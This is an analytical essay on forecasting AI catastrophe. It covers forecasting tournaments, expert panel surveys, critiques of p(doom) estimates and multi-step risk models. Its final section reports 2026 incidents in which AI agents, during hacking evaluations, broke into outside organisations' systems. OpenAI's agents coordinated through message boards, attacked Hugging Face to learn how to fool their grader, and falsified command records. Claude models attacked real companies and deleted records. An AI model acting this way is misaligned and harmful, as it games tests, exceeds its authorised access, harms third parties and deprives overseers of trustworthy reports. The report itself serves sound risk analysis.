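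Across all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. So neither a good forecasting record nor specialist knowledge gave a clear overall advantage. This is a respectable result for superforecasters, because they matched specialists on the specialists' own subjects. Both groups did far better than educated members of the public.

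Individual forecasters didn't beat a formula that extended existing trends. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but still didn't beat the formula. The questions favored simple formulas, since many concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. Still, these results don't show unusual foresight that would justify trusting either group's forecasts of extinction, which has no past trend to extend.

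The institute also found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy on the short-term questions and their concern about long-term risks. A policymaker therefore can't settle the dispute by adopting the extinction probability given by the most accurate participants. The comparison covered only three years and few questions about AI, and skill at forecasting very rare events is especially hard to measure.

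More forecasts can be checked in 2030. One concerns whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

### What skeptics and worried experts still disagreed about

Some readers of the tournament's results thought participants had covered too many subjects to engage properly with AI, so in April and May 2023 the institute brought together 22 people to discuss only AI for eight weeks. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes this as an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why.

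The researchers chose 11 domain experts who were concerned about AI and 11 skeptics, of whom nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and others in effective altruism suggested the concerned participants. Because the researchers picked people who strongly disagreed, the gap between the groups doesn't show how divided experts are in general.

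At the start, the median skeptic gave a 0.10% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 25%. Eight weeks later, the figures were 0.12% and 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed this to the attention AI risk had received after the release of GPT-4, rather than to anything the skeptics had said.

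The definition of catastrophe covered only extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, so it left out many futures in which people survive but lose control. When the researchers asked instead about more than 60% of humanity dying within five years, the skeptics' median rose to 1% and the concerned group's to 32%.

Little of the disagreement came from misunderstanding. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31, and each group could summarize the other's arguments well. The groups still disagreed about how soon AI would far surpass people, how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. Skeptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. Concerned participants pointed out that more intelligent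 species, such as humans, have often driven others to extinction.

The researchers also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change people's minds. One of the best was whether METR, the nonprofit that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find before 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The skeptics gave this about a 1% chance, but said such a finding would raise their estimate of catastrophe from about 0.1% to 1%. Without such a finding, the concerned group would worry less. Weighing both outcomes, the researchers expected the answer to narrow the gap between the estimates of a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

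The two groups' forecasts were much closer when the researchers asked about the next thousand years. The median skeptic put the chance that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people's lives much worse at 30%, and the median concerned participant put it at 40%. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people at most economically relevant thinking by 2100. But the concerned group expected that by 2045 AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, while the skeptics didn't expect this until 2450.

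Timing probably explains much of the agreement, because a risk spread over ten centuries adds up even if little of it falls before 2100. But the thousand-year question also covered more kinds of harm, and the researchers' comparison doesn't separate the two effects.

One skeptic argued that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying warrants the same policy response as a 25% chance. This argument is reasonable for testing AI systems for dangerous abilities. It is less reasonable for a long halt to AI development, because a government that expects AI to take over in 2450 has centuries to prepare, rather than the roughly two decades it would have if it expected a takeover in 2045.

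### What the expert panel says now

The tournament and the collaboration predate most of today's AI systems. In 2025 the institute started surveying its standing panel every month (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). The panel includes computer scientists, economists and members of the public.

Superforecasters on the panel no longer expect slower progress than experts do. In Wave 8, from April and May 2026, both groups gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. If that happens, the median superforecaster expects it in 2047 and the median expert in 2050, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected advanced AI 14 years later than experts did, but that tournament used a different definition and had different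 participants.

The panel may still be underestimating AI. METR measures AI progress by the length of the software tasks a model can complete, based on how long they take a human expert. Experts and superforecasters predicted that by the end of 2026 the best model would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about three and a half hours. Before the survey closed, METR reported a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

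In Wave 9 (May and June 2026), the institute asked for the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. It published these medians for experts in its highlights.

| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The Forecasting Research Institute says rapid AI progress multiplies the risk of catastrophe roughly fivefold. That is right for the risk by 2050 and 2100, but the risk by 2030 rises more than 12-fold. Forecasters explained that fast progress would leave society less time to adapt. Some who gave lower estimates expected smaller disasters to prompt protective laws before anything killed a tenth of humanity.

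The experts' forecast for 2100 ranges from 2% to 10%, depending on the assumed speed of progress. In the tournament, the corresponding medians were about 2% for superforecasters and 12% for AI experts. A policymaker's assumption about speed may matter nearly as much as which group they believe. Different assumptions about speed can't explain the whole dispute, though, since the skeptics in the 2023 collaboration also thought that powerful AI would probably arrive this century.

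The panel's experts put the risk by 2050 at 5% even if progress is rapid. The tournament's AI experts gave the same figure without any assumption about speed. This comparison doesn't show that experts have become less worried, because the tournament relied on a few dozen volunteers, while the panel draws on a wider range of professions.

Superforecasters are more worried than experts about smaller disasters. They gave a 70% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage, while experts gave 62% and the public 35%. Experts and superforecasters both thought that such an event, if it happens, has an even chance of coming by 2035. They most often expected the cause to be cyberattacks or errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. Governments have good reason to prepare for disasters of this size even if they distrust every forecast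 of mass death.

AI at the end of 2026 doesn't fit either of the panel's two scenarios well. In software, leading models have already gone beyond the capable assistant described in the slow scenario, and they often complete tasks on their own that would take a skilled person a day or more. But the rapid scenario also covers physical tasks, and robots are still far from matching the best humans at those. The slow-progress figures therefore look too optimistic to use as a default, though the rapid-progress figures assume much that hasn't happened yet.

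Combining the two sets of figures would require a probability for each scenario. The Forecasting Research Institute initially reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030, but the survey had actually asked what percentage of panelists would choose "rapid progress" as the best description of events at the end of 2030. Someone who felt sure that progress would be moderate, but expected 23% of panelists to choose "rapid progress", would also have answered 23%. The institute corrected its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*, after readers noticed the problem.

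The panel also considered the benefits of rapid AI progress in Wave 10, from June and July 2026, which appears to be the latest wave published. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expected tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 500,000 people in 2050 if progress is rapid and 1.65 million if it is slow.

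That would save 1.15 million lives in that year. By the Wave 9 figures, rapid progress also adds four percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe by 2050 that would kill at least 800 million people, which amounts to 32 million expected deaths. Saving lives at the 2050 rate would take about 28 years to offset those deaths. This rough comparison leaves out any catastrophe after 2050 and other benefits, including the ten extra years that experts think rapid progress would add to US life expectancy by 2100.

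## Whether a probability of catastrophe can be justified

Estimates from the surveys and tournaments differ by factors of hundreds, and policymakers have no good way to choose among them. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), two Princeton computer scientists, conclude in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should use none of them. They argue that nobody has justified any particular probability of extinction from AI in a way that should persuade a skeptic, though they don't object in principle to putting probabilities on unique events.

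### The case against using the numbers

One way to justify a probability is by induction from how often similar things have happened. A car insurer, for example, estimates a driver's risk from past accidents among similar drivers, who are called the reference class. Choosing a different class might change the estimate by 20%. For extinction caused by AI, people have proposed reference classes such as animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't use any of these to estimate how likely people are to build AI far more capable than themselves, or to lose control of it.

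Forecasters can also deduce a probability from a theory of how the event would happen. Asteroid impacts are the best example among extinction risks. Scientists have recorded thousands of small impacts, and they can use the relation between an impact's energy and its frequency to estimate how often much larger ones occur. Using physics and data from nuclear weapons tests, they can work out how large an impact would raise enough dust to darken the sky and ruin world agriculture. Together, these estimates give a defensible probability for a disaster that nobody has observed.

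Data are much less useful without an understanding of the physics behind them. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by the blogger titotal, uses a record of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years, in which attacks become steadily rarer as the death toll rises. Extending that trend to the whole human population gives a 3-in-a-billion chance that a terrorist attack causes extinction in the next 50 years. But the trend holds over about three orders of magnitude of death toll and the extension covers another seven, so a very slight change in the trend could make the estimate a thousand times lower. AI has caused too few deaths to provide even a trend like this, and deaths from today's systems would be a poor guide to the dangers of later ones.

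Theories of AI progress are also weak. Some researchers assume that human-level AI will need about as much computation as the human brain, then estimate when computers will be that powerful. Narayanan and Kapoor consider these assumptions far more tenuous than those used to estimate the risk of asteroid impacts. The method also doesn't address loss of control.

That leaves subjective judgment, which they call "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the 2022 tournament, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates for extinction by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%, even after months of debate. The written explanations were mostly speculation that anyone could offer. In one scenario, AI cools the planet because computers run faster in the cold, and accidentally wipes out humanity.

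Narayanan and Kapoor think it matters whether a probability of catastrophe can be justified because governments owe people an explanation for restricting their freedom. In their view, a liberal state should not limit freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Their example is restricting the open release of AI models, which would definitely burden some people and companies because of a speculative risk.

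The principle is a serious objection to expensive restrictions, but it doesn't clearly favor leaving developers alone. If AI is dangerous, its developers are imposing a risk on people who never agreed to it. The belief that AI is safe enough is also controversial.

### How long a track record would have to be

A forecaster who can't explain an estimate might still point to a good record. Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to argue that no record could be long enough. Forecaster F knows the true probability of every event and states it. Forecaster G does the same but never goes below 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. They ask how many forecasts it would take for F to have a 95% chance of outscoring G.

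G's minimum, e, is 0.01 here. The two forecasters differ only when p is below e, which happens on one event in a hundred. On such an event, F's expected advantage is p ln(p/e) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − e)) under the logarithmic score and (e − p)² under the Brier score. Averaged over all events, the advantage is about e²/4 under the logarithmic score and e³/3 under the Brier score, both tiny.

Luck has a much larger effect. Narayanan and Kapoor put the variance of each forecaster's score at about 0.1 per event, so an average over N events has a standard error of √(0.1/N). For that error to equal F's advantage, N must be 0.1 ÷ (e²/4)² for the logarithmic score and 0.1 ÷ (e³/3)² for the Brier score. That gives about 160 million and 900 billion events, consistent with the published estimates of roughly a hundred million and a trillion. Strictly applying the 95% standard would make both numbers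 about five times larger.

These figures assume that F and G forecast different events, so most of the noise comes from one of them getting harder questions or worse luck. If both answered the same questions, as they could in a tournament, they would get identical scores on 99% of them, and most of the noise would cancel.

The calculation then depends on how much the difference between their scores varies. Under the logarithmic score, F loses ln(e/p) relative to G when a rare event happens and gains about e − p when it doesn't. Averaged over all events, the variance of this difference is about e²/4, the same as F's average advantage. For F to have a 95% chance of being ahead after N events, its expected lead, N × e²/4, must be 1.645 times the lead's standard deviation, √(N × e²/4). Solving for N gives 4 × 1.645² ÷ e², or about 10.8/e². The same steps give about 8.1/e² for the Brier score,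 where the variance is e⁴/3.

| Scoring rule | F's average advantage per event | Events needed, different questions | Events needed, same questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 0.000025 | About 160 million | About 108,000 |
| Brier | 0.00000033 | About 900 billion | About 81,000 |

A simple count is a useful check. Of 108,000 events, about 1,080 would have a true probability below 1%. G's forecasts imply that about 11 of those will happen, while the true probabilities imply about 5, a gap just large enough to rule out luck. Counts this small don't quite follow a normal distribution, and allowing for that raises the number of events required under the logarithmic score to about 140,000.

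So it would take roughly 100,000 forecasts, which is less than a thousandth of Narayanan and Kapoor's lower figure but still far more than anyone has made. A person making ten forecasts a day would need about 27 years to make that many, and the 2022 tournament will eventually yield 172.

In principle, however, organizers could detect the fault with somewhat more than a thousand questions if they asked only about events with true probabilities below 1%. Larger errors would show up with fewer questions. For example, someone who gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events should expect three to happen. If the 1% were right, there would be only a 5% chance that none did.

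Better scoring can't show whether skill at forecasting rare floods or plane crashes carries over to forecasting extinction from AI. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster with an excellent record on elections who announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. Nobody should believe this prediction, because elections are too unlike alien landings. This objection is stronger than the one about sample size, and a longer record wouldn't remove it.

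### Why refusing to give a number doesn't avoid a judgment

Hickman (2024), who worked for the forecasting site Metaculus, replies in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that people who reject numerical forecasts still make forecasts in words. Hickman points out that Narayanan and Kapoor themselves expect restrictions on AI development to increase existential risk. That is a claim about probabilities, so one can ask how large the increase would be.

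Describing likelihood in words also hides disagreement. Hickman cites an exercise in which 23 NATO officers interpreted common expressions of likelihood in widely different ways. Numbers only partly solve this problem. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called a p(doom) of 15% optimistic, while Narayanan and Kapoor would reserve that word for a figure about a thousand times lower. But the numbers at least show how much they differ.

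In Hickman's example, one person puts the existential risk from AI at one in a million and another puts it at 10%. They see a 1% and an 80% chance, respectively, of a hugely disruptive AI-enabled cyberattack, which would raise their estimates of existential risk to one in a thousand and 10.2%. The first person's numbers are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of facing a one-in-a-thousand risk already amounts to one in 100,000, ten times that person's original estimate. The error helps Hickman's case, because nobody could have caught it if the first person had only called the risk negligible.

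Probability forecasts can also track changing evidence. On Metaculus, the forecast that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 stood at 34% in mid-December 2021 and reached 70% on February 11, 2022, thirteen days before the invasion. Two days earlier, Al Jazeera published an article headed "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine". This example supports forecasting, but it doesn't show that forecasts of extinction are any good, because wars have many precedents and everyone soon learned the outcome of this one forecast.

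*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends using rough probabilities because some decisions can't wait for better estimates. It compares AI to the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 after engineers had warned NASA not to launch. The engineers had no large statistical trials, but NASA still had to decide whether to launch. Governments are in a similar position, since doing nothing about AI is also a choice. The comparison is imperfect because the engineers could examine damaged seals from earlier flights, which is better evidence than anyone has about extinction from AI.

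Explicit estimates can also make a dispute easier to settle. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* describes a decades-long deadlock in California over what to do with old offshore oil platforms. After a model focused the argument on specific assumptions and options, 20 of the 22 organizations involved agreed on a plan, and the legislature passed it almost unanimously. This suggests that a model can help locate a disagreement, but not that a model of extinction would be accurate, since oil platforms are far easier to model than AI.

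Narayanan and Kapoor, citing Friedman and Zeckhauser, note that two identical probabilities can call for different policies if one rests on much better evidence. A 1% risk from a well-understood machine and a 1% guess about AI shouldn't automatically lead to the same law. For AI, the evidence is thin and reasonable people disagree widely, but a reader can't tell either of those things from a single number.

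### Uncertainty in both directions

If forecasts of AI catastrophe are unreliable, so are assurances that the risk is low. One reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay asked how, given this uncertainty, they could be confident that restricting AI development would increase the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor favor policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and the reader suggested that policies should also help if the risk is high.

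*High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* argues for urgent research and precautions if there is even a 1% chance that, within a decade, people will develop technology that humanity couldn't be confident of surviving. Anyone who rejects this conclusion by saying that the chance is lower needs a reason for the lower estimate, and a lack of evidence about AI isn't one.

A lack of evidence doesn't justify an estimate of 1% either. titotal imagines someone who knows little about volcanoes and, trying to be humble, gives a 5% chance that the Yellowstone supervolcano will have a massive eruption in the next 50 years. The scientific estimate is about 0.007%. People can be very uncertain about a subject and still have good reason to think an event is extremely unlikely. The case for taking AI more seriously has to come from specific reasons for worry, such as companies deliberately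 trying to build systems more capable than people.

The known biases don't settle whether published estimates are too high or too low. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the estimates are probably too high, because people who think AI will transform the world are more likely to go into AI research, a high p(doom) can be a sign of commitment in AI safety circles, and many forecasters have ties to effective altruism. They also argue that the logarithmic score penalizes underestimates of rare events so heavily that it encourages forecasters to choose the high end of their range. This second argument is weak because, as they acknowledge in a footnote, forecasters who are unsure of the probability do best under such a scoring rule by reporting the mean of their range.

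Other biases lower the estimates. People tend to expect the future to resemble the present, and some avoid information that would frighten them. Groupthink can raise or lower estimates. As titotal explains, if the first prominent person to estimate a risk says 5%, that can become the moderate position, but if they had said 0.1%, that might have become the norm.

Narayanan and Kapoor leave out reasons the risk might be underestimated because they think the burden of proof lies with people who want to restrict freedom. This is a poor way to find out how large a risk is, since it corrects only for overestimation, though it may be a fair rule for a legislature deciding who has to make the case for a new law.

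### Multiplying the steps to disaster

Some forecasters try to improve on a bare guess by dividing a catastrophe into steps. The best-known example, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2022), was written at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. It estimates the chance that by 2070 AI systems will seek power in ways nobody intended and permanently disempower humanity. These systems would outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as hacking or military strategy. They would also make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain from power over people.

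Each probability below assumes that all the earlier steps have happened.

| Step | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than dangerous ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some of the systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 14% |
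| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| The result is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith warns readers to hold these numbers "very lightly". Low and high values for each step gave totals from about 1% to about 40%, and even the central estimate varied between 1% and 10% with Carlsmith's mood. By May 2022 the central estimate had risen above 10%, but Carlsmith didn't publish new figures for the steps.

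With this method, critics can identify which step they reject and update the estimate. AI agents have advanced so quickly, and companies have adopted them so eagerly, that the first two steps now look much more likely than in 2021. Setting both to 100% and leaving the other steps unchanged raises the overall probability to 9.9%.

The method can also go badly wrong. In 2015 the election forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination by dividing the race into six stages and assuming a 50% chance of surviving each. titotal thinks Silver's most likely mistake was ignoring the connection between stages. A candidate who survives the early stages has probably shown strengths that will help in the later ones, so the later probabilities should have been higher.

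Carlsmith recognizes this danger and also that people hesitate to give any step a very high probability. Six steps at 90% each give 53%, but twelve give only 28%, so dividing the same story into more steps can make it seem less likely. Carlsmith tried a version with three steps and again got about 5%, which is only slightly reassuring because he already knew the first answer. However, a forecaster who gives one overall number may forget how many things have to go wrong.

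*AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) calculates the risk of catastrophe from four ways humanity could survive. AI progress could stall, people could ban dangerous AI, powerful AI could have no goals that lead it to destroy us, or people could detect and disable AI that has such goals. Catastrophe requires all four to fail. If each has a 50% chance of working when the earlier ones have failed, the risk is 6.25%. The risk falls to 0.01% if each chance is 90%, and rises to 66% if each is 10%.

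Vredenburgh, in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle*, observes that people usually assume humanity will survive and ask what could destroy it, whereas with survival stories they assume destruction and ask what could prevent it. The arithmetic is the same, but the starting point may influence the answers, because people have to find reasons for survival instead of reasons for disaster.

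### Uncertain steps and missing routes

In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates argues that forecasters go wrong by giving each step a single probability. Bates surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk, who gave probabilities for six steps based on Carlsmith's, this time assuming that someone builds artificial general intelligence. Multiplying the average answers gave an 18.7% risk of catastrophe.

Bates then had a computer pick one respondent's answer at random for each step, multiply the six answers, and repeat the process 5,000 times. About half of the results were below 3%, and about 5% were 50% or higher.

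A simpler case shows why the results are so lopsided. Suppose a forecaster thinks that each of six steps has a probability of either 10% or 90%, with equal chance and independently of the other steps. The average for each step is 50%, so the mean of the product is 0.5⁶, or 1.6%. The median result has three high steps and three low ones, which gives 0.9³ × 0.1³, or 0.07%. The mean is about 21 times the median. Over half of the mean comes from the one combination in 64 in which every step is high and the risk is 53%. High steps can't make up for low ones, because multiplying by even a 100% probability leaves the product unchanged.

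Bates's headline estimate is 1.6%, which happens to match the mean in this example. But Bates's figure is a geometric mean, a kind of average that very low values pull down sharply. The ordinary mean of the simulations was about 9.7%. When Bates reran the model without the most extreme answers, the geometric mean rose to about 7%, so the headline estimate depended heavily on a few very optimistic respondents.

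The ordinary mean is the right figure for a policy decision. Suppose 95 of an airline's 100 planes are perfectly safe and five are certain to crash on their next flight. The median plane has no chance of crashing, but a passenger who boards one at random has a 5% chance of dying. Similarly, a government that doesn't know whether AI is very dangerous or nearly harmless has to account for both possibilities. So Bates doesn't show that people overestimate the risk.

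Bates makes a better case for research into which situation we are in, since the airline would want to find the five bad planes. The survey suggests looking at whether a misbehaving AI would go on to disempower humanity. Respondents who considered themselves experts gave this a 76% chance, compared with 57% among all respondents, and that gap explains nearly all of the difference between the experts' overall estimate and everyone else's.

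Bates acknowledges that the simulation fails if the steps are connected. In the simplified case, the mean risk rises from 1.6% to about 27% if one underlying fact, such as how hard AI is to control, makes all six probabilities high or all six low. In *What are the odds?*, Grossi (2025) makes a related criticism of the four protections, arguing that for someone with no idea how well they work, the relationships between them make the probability of doom higher than it first appears.

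Step-by-step estimates also omit any disaster that happens in a different way. Carlsmith describes the 5% as a lower bound and would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking scenarios that don't fit the six steps. The higher figure still excludes catastrophes that people use AI to cause on purpose.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) adds the probabilities of two routes to doom. Its formula is p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄, where p₁ is the chance that transformative AI arrives and p₂ the chance that it then takes over. Doom follows if the AI is badly aligned (probability p₃), or if it is well aligned but people can't correct it (probability p₄). If all four probabilities are 50%, the first route contributes 12.5% and the second 6.25%, so a forecaster who considered only the first would miss a third of the risk.

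*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* makes the same point about sudden and gradual disasters. A forecaster who estimates the chance that a particular catastrophe ends in extinction or permanent disempowerment must add the chance of reaching the same end without that catastrophe, for example through a slow loss of human influence. Leaving this out amounts to assuming its probability is zero. Omitting routes always pushes an estimate down, but the guesses for the remaining steps could still be too high.

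### The policies a forecast already assumes

Almost every catastrophe forecast includes a guess about what governments and companies will do. Carlsmith gives only 65% to the step involving $1 trillion in damage, partly because smaller but still serious failures would probably come first and lead to product recalls, new laws and perhaps international bans, much as nuclear accidents led some countries to use less nuclear power. In giving the next step 40%, Carlsmith also allows for the possibility that the world will respond effectively.

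The 5% is therefore an estimate of the danger that remains after people have tried to reduce it. A government that reads it as the danger of doing nothing could reject the measures that keep the estimate low. In the model by Cappelen and colleagues, a ban on dangerous AI is one of the four protections. If each has a 50% chance of working, the risk is 6.25%. A government might consider that too low to justify a ban and rule one out, which would double the risk to 12.5%.

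Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay argued that probabilities are useless for AI risk because it has no natural baseline. Scientists can estimate how often large asteroids would hit the Earth if nobody tried to deflect them, and how much the climate would warm if nobody tried to cut emissions. But AI would not exist without human activity, and companies work on making their systems controllable anyway because customers want products that do as they are told.

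Forecasters can choose a baseline even if no natural one exists. They could estimate the risk if current laws and safety spending stay as they are, then estimate it again with one specified change. The superforecasters who compared COVID-19 policies did something similar. Jurkovic's estimate of 50% "absent a substantial deliberate slowdown" is more useful than Hubinger's figure of more than 10%, because Hubinger's came with no stated condition. But a government would still need to know how much of a slowdown counts as substantial.

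## What incidents with AI systems add to the catastrophe forecasts

When Narayanan and Kapoor rejected probability estimates of AI catastrophe in 2024, nearly all the evidence that AI might escape human control came from theory and laboratory experiments. In 2026, AI systems made by OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside organizations' computers without authorization. Forecasters now have to decide how much those break-ins should change their estimates.

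### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI tested the hacking skills of several models on a set of tasks called ExploitGym. In each task, an AI agent (a model that acts on a computer by itself) had to use a known flaw in software to obtain a secret code. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from the internet and from each other.

Many of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other came from those 198. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat, and some found they could leave messages for others in a software store they all used.

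Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying what happened next. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

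The agents were trying to pass the test. Within hours they had worked out how to calculate the secret code for any task. But some had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and concluded that the grader would also check whether they had used the intended flaw. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked, so that they could fool it. Of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the grader. OpenAI's version of the grader didn't make that check, so the attack didn't raise their scores.

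The agents often acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board at the time took part anyway. Some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chance of passing, in order to get results that would help the others. Only three to six agents considered alerting a human, and none did. About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified records of commands, which were small tests of a way to deceive the grader. Wijk and colleagues found little sign that agents were trying to hide from people.

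The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data and company credentials. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence that they tampered with its public models or datasets. The agents also entered accounts on four other services, according to eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (2026). They took full control of a research cluster inside OpenAI as well. OpenAI says none of this affected its customers' data.

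The investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, and they expect some of its errors remain. Their agreement with OpenAI also excluded the questions of whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances and how training produced their behavior. Both questions matter a great deal for forecasts of catastrophe.

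### The intrusions by Claude models

Anthropic described four incidents in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September 2026. In each, a version of its model Claude was doing a hacking exercise built by the same outside partner. The instructions told Claude it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected.

Claude Mythos 5 carried out the most elaborate of the four intrusions. It uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, 15 systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the exercise's fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An internal research model broke into outside accounts but stopped when it recognized that they were real. When researchers reran that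 exercise from earlier points, the model usually continued, so it may have stopped the first time by luck. In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after trying and failing to abandon its task.

In July, Anthropic disclosed the first three cases in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and treated them as closer to operational failures, because Claude seemed to think that the internet was part of the simulation. Anthropic withdrew that explanation after further experiments. When researchers edited Mythos 5's transcript to make it clearer that the targets were real, the model still attacked unless the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents to biased reasoning and recklessness, but it found no coordination between agents, no concealment and no goal beyond the exercise.

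These cases don't provide the frequencies that critics of the forecasts asked for. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts in which Claude might have reached the internet and found intrusions in six, about 1 in 23,500. But when researchers recreated the situation Mythos 5 had faced, the model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. A forecaster could use either group of cases as the reference class, and the two rates differ by a factor of nearly 19,000. Physics connects small asteroid impacts to large ones, but nobody has a similar theory that connects a stolen database to human extinction.

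### What a catastrophe would also need

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by more than 100 experts, defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, when regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. This would require systems that can undermine human control, tend to do so, and are deployed where they have the opportunity. The report concluded that current systems lacked the necessary abilities. It came out in February 2026, before anyone had disclosed these incidents, and used only evidence published before December 2025.

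Parts of its assessment are now out of date. It found that agents reliably failed at longer tasks and lost track of their progress, but the Claude models worked on their exercises for about 10 to 34 hours, and OpenAI's agents divided up projects that lasted for days. The incidents are also good evidence that some systems will act against their developers' intentions outside the laboratory, and that companies sometimes give them the opportunity by mistake.

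Earlier research most lacked evidence from real systems. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies of models released up to mid-2025 and judged loss of control "weakly plausible". The phrase describes the strength of the evidence, not a probability. None of the studies gave strong grounds for expecting the same behavior in the real world. The 2026 incidents partly fill that gap, though they too began in artificial tests, with some safeguards switched off.

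Uuk and colleagues also describe a scale with three levels. "Deviation" does little harm and is easy to stop, "bounded" loss of control is severe but possible to stop, and "strict" loss of control is severe and very hard to stop. The 2026 incidents belong at or near the bottom of this scale. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts think an event that kills 50 people or costs $100 billion is likely by 2050, and the 2026 incidents did far less harm than that.

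The agents were also poor at keeping themselves running. On July 12 many of them stopped at the same moment, probably because an outside process ended their runs, and the attack faded. When Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day, some waited for the service to come back. The knowledge they shared on message boards outlasted them. OpenAI had unknowingly erased one board in the first week of July, but agents built another within days. After July 13, a new group of agents found the second board and adopted methods that earlier agents had left there.

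To cause a catastrophe, AI systems would need to be able to kill a large part of humanity or take power from governments, which is far harder than stealing data. They would have to keep operating while people tried to stop them. Every response would also have to fail, including those of the developer, the victims, rival companies and governments, which have already begun to react. In July, for example, Hugging Face's defenses detected the intrusion.

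*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (August 2026) repeats that current systems can't cause a full loss of control. It cites the International AI Safety Report for this rather than reassessing the claim in light of the incidents. The conclusion still looks right for the systems involved, but the margin by which they fall short is smaller than it appeared in February.

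### How much the incidents should change a forecast

Bayes' rule is the correct way to revise a probability when new evidence arrives. It requires a starting probability and an estimate of how many times more likely the evidence is if the danger is real than if it isn't. The forecaster converts the starting probability to odds, multiplies them by that ratio, and converts the result back to a probability.

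Suppose the 2026 incidents were three times as likely if AI is on course to cause a catastrophe as if it is not. Someone who had put the chance of catastrophe at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, would raise the odds to 3 to 9, or 25%. Someone who started at 1%, or odds of 1 to 99, would raise them to 3 to 99, or about 3%.

Counting cases gives the same answer. Out of 1,000 possible futures, the first person thinks 100 are dangerous and 900 are safe. If incidents like these happen in 60% of dangerous futures and 20% of safe ones, they happen in 60 dangerous futures and 180 safe ones. Of the 240 futures with such incidents, 60 are dangerous, or 25%.

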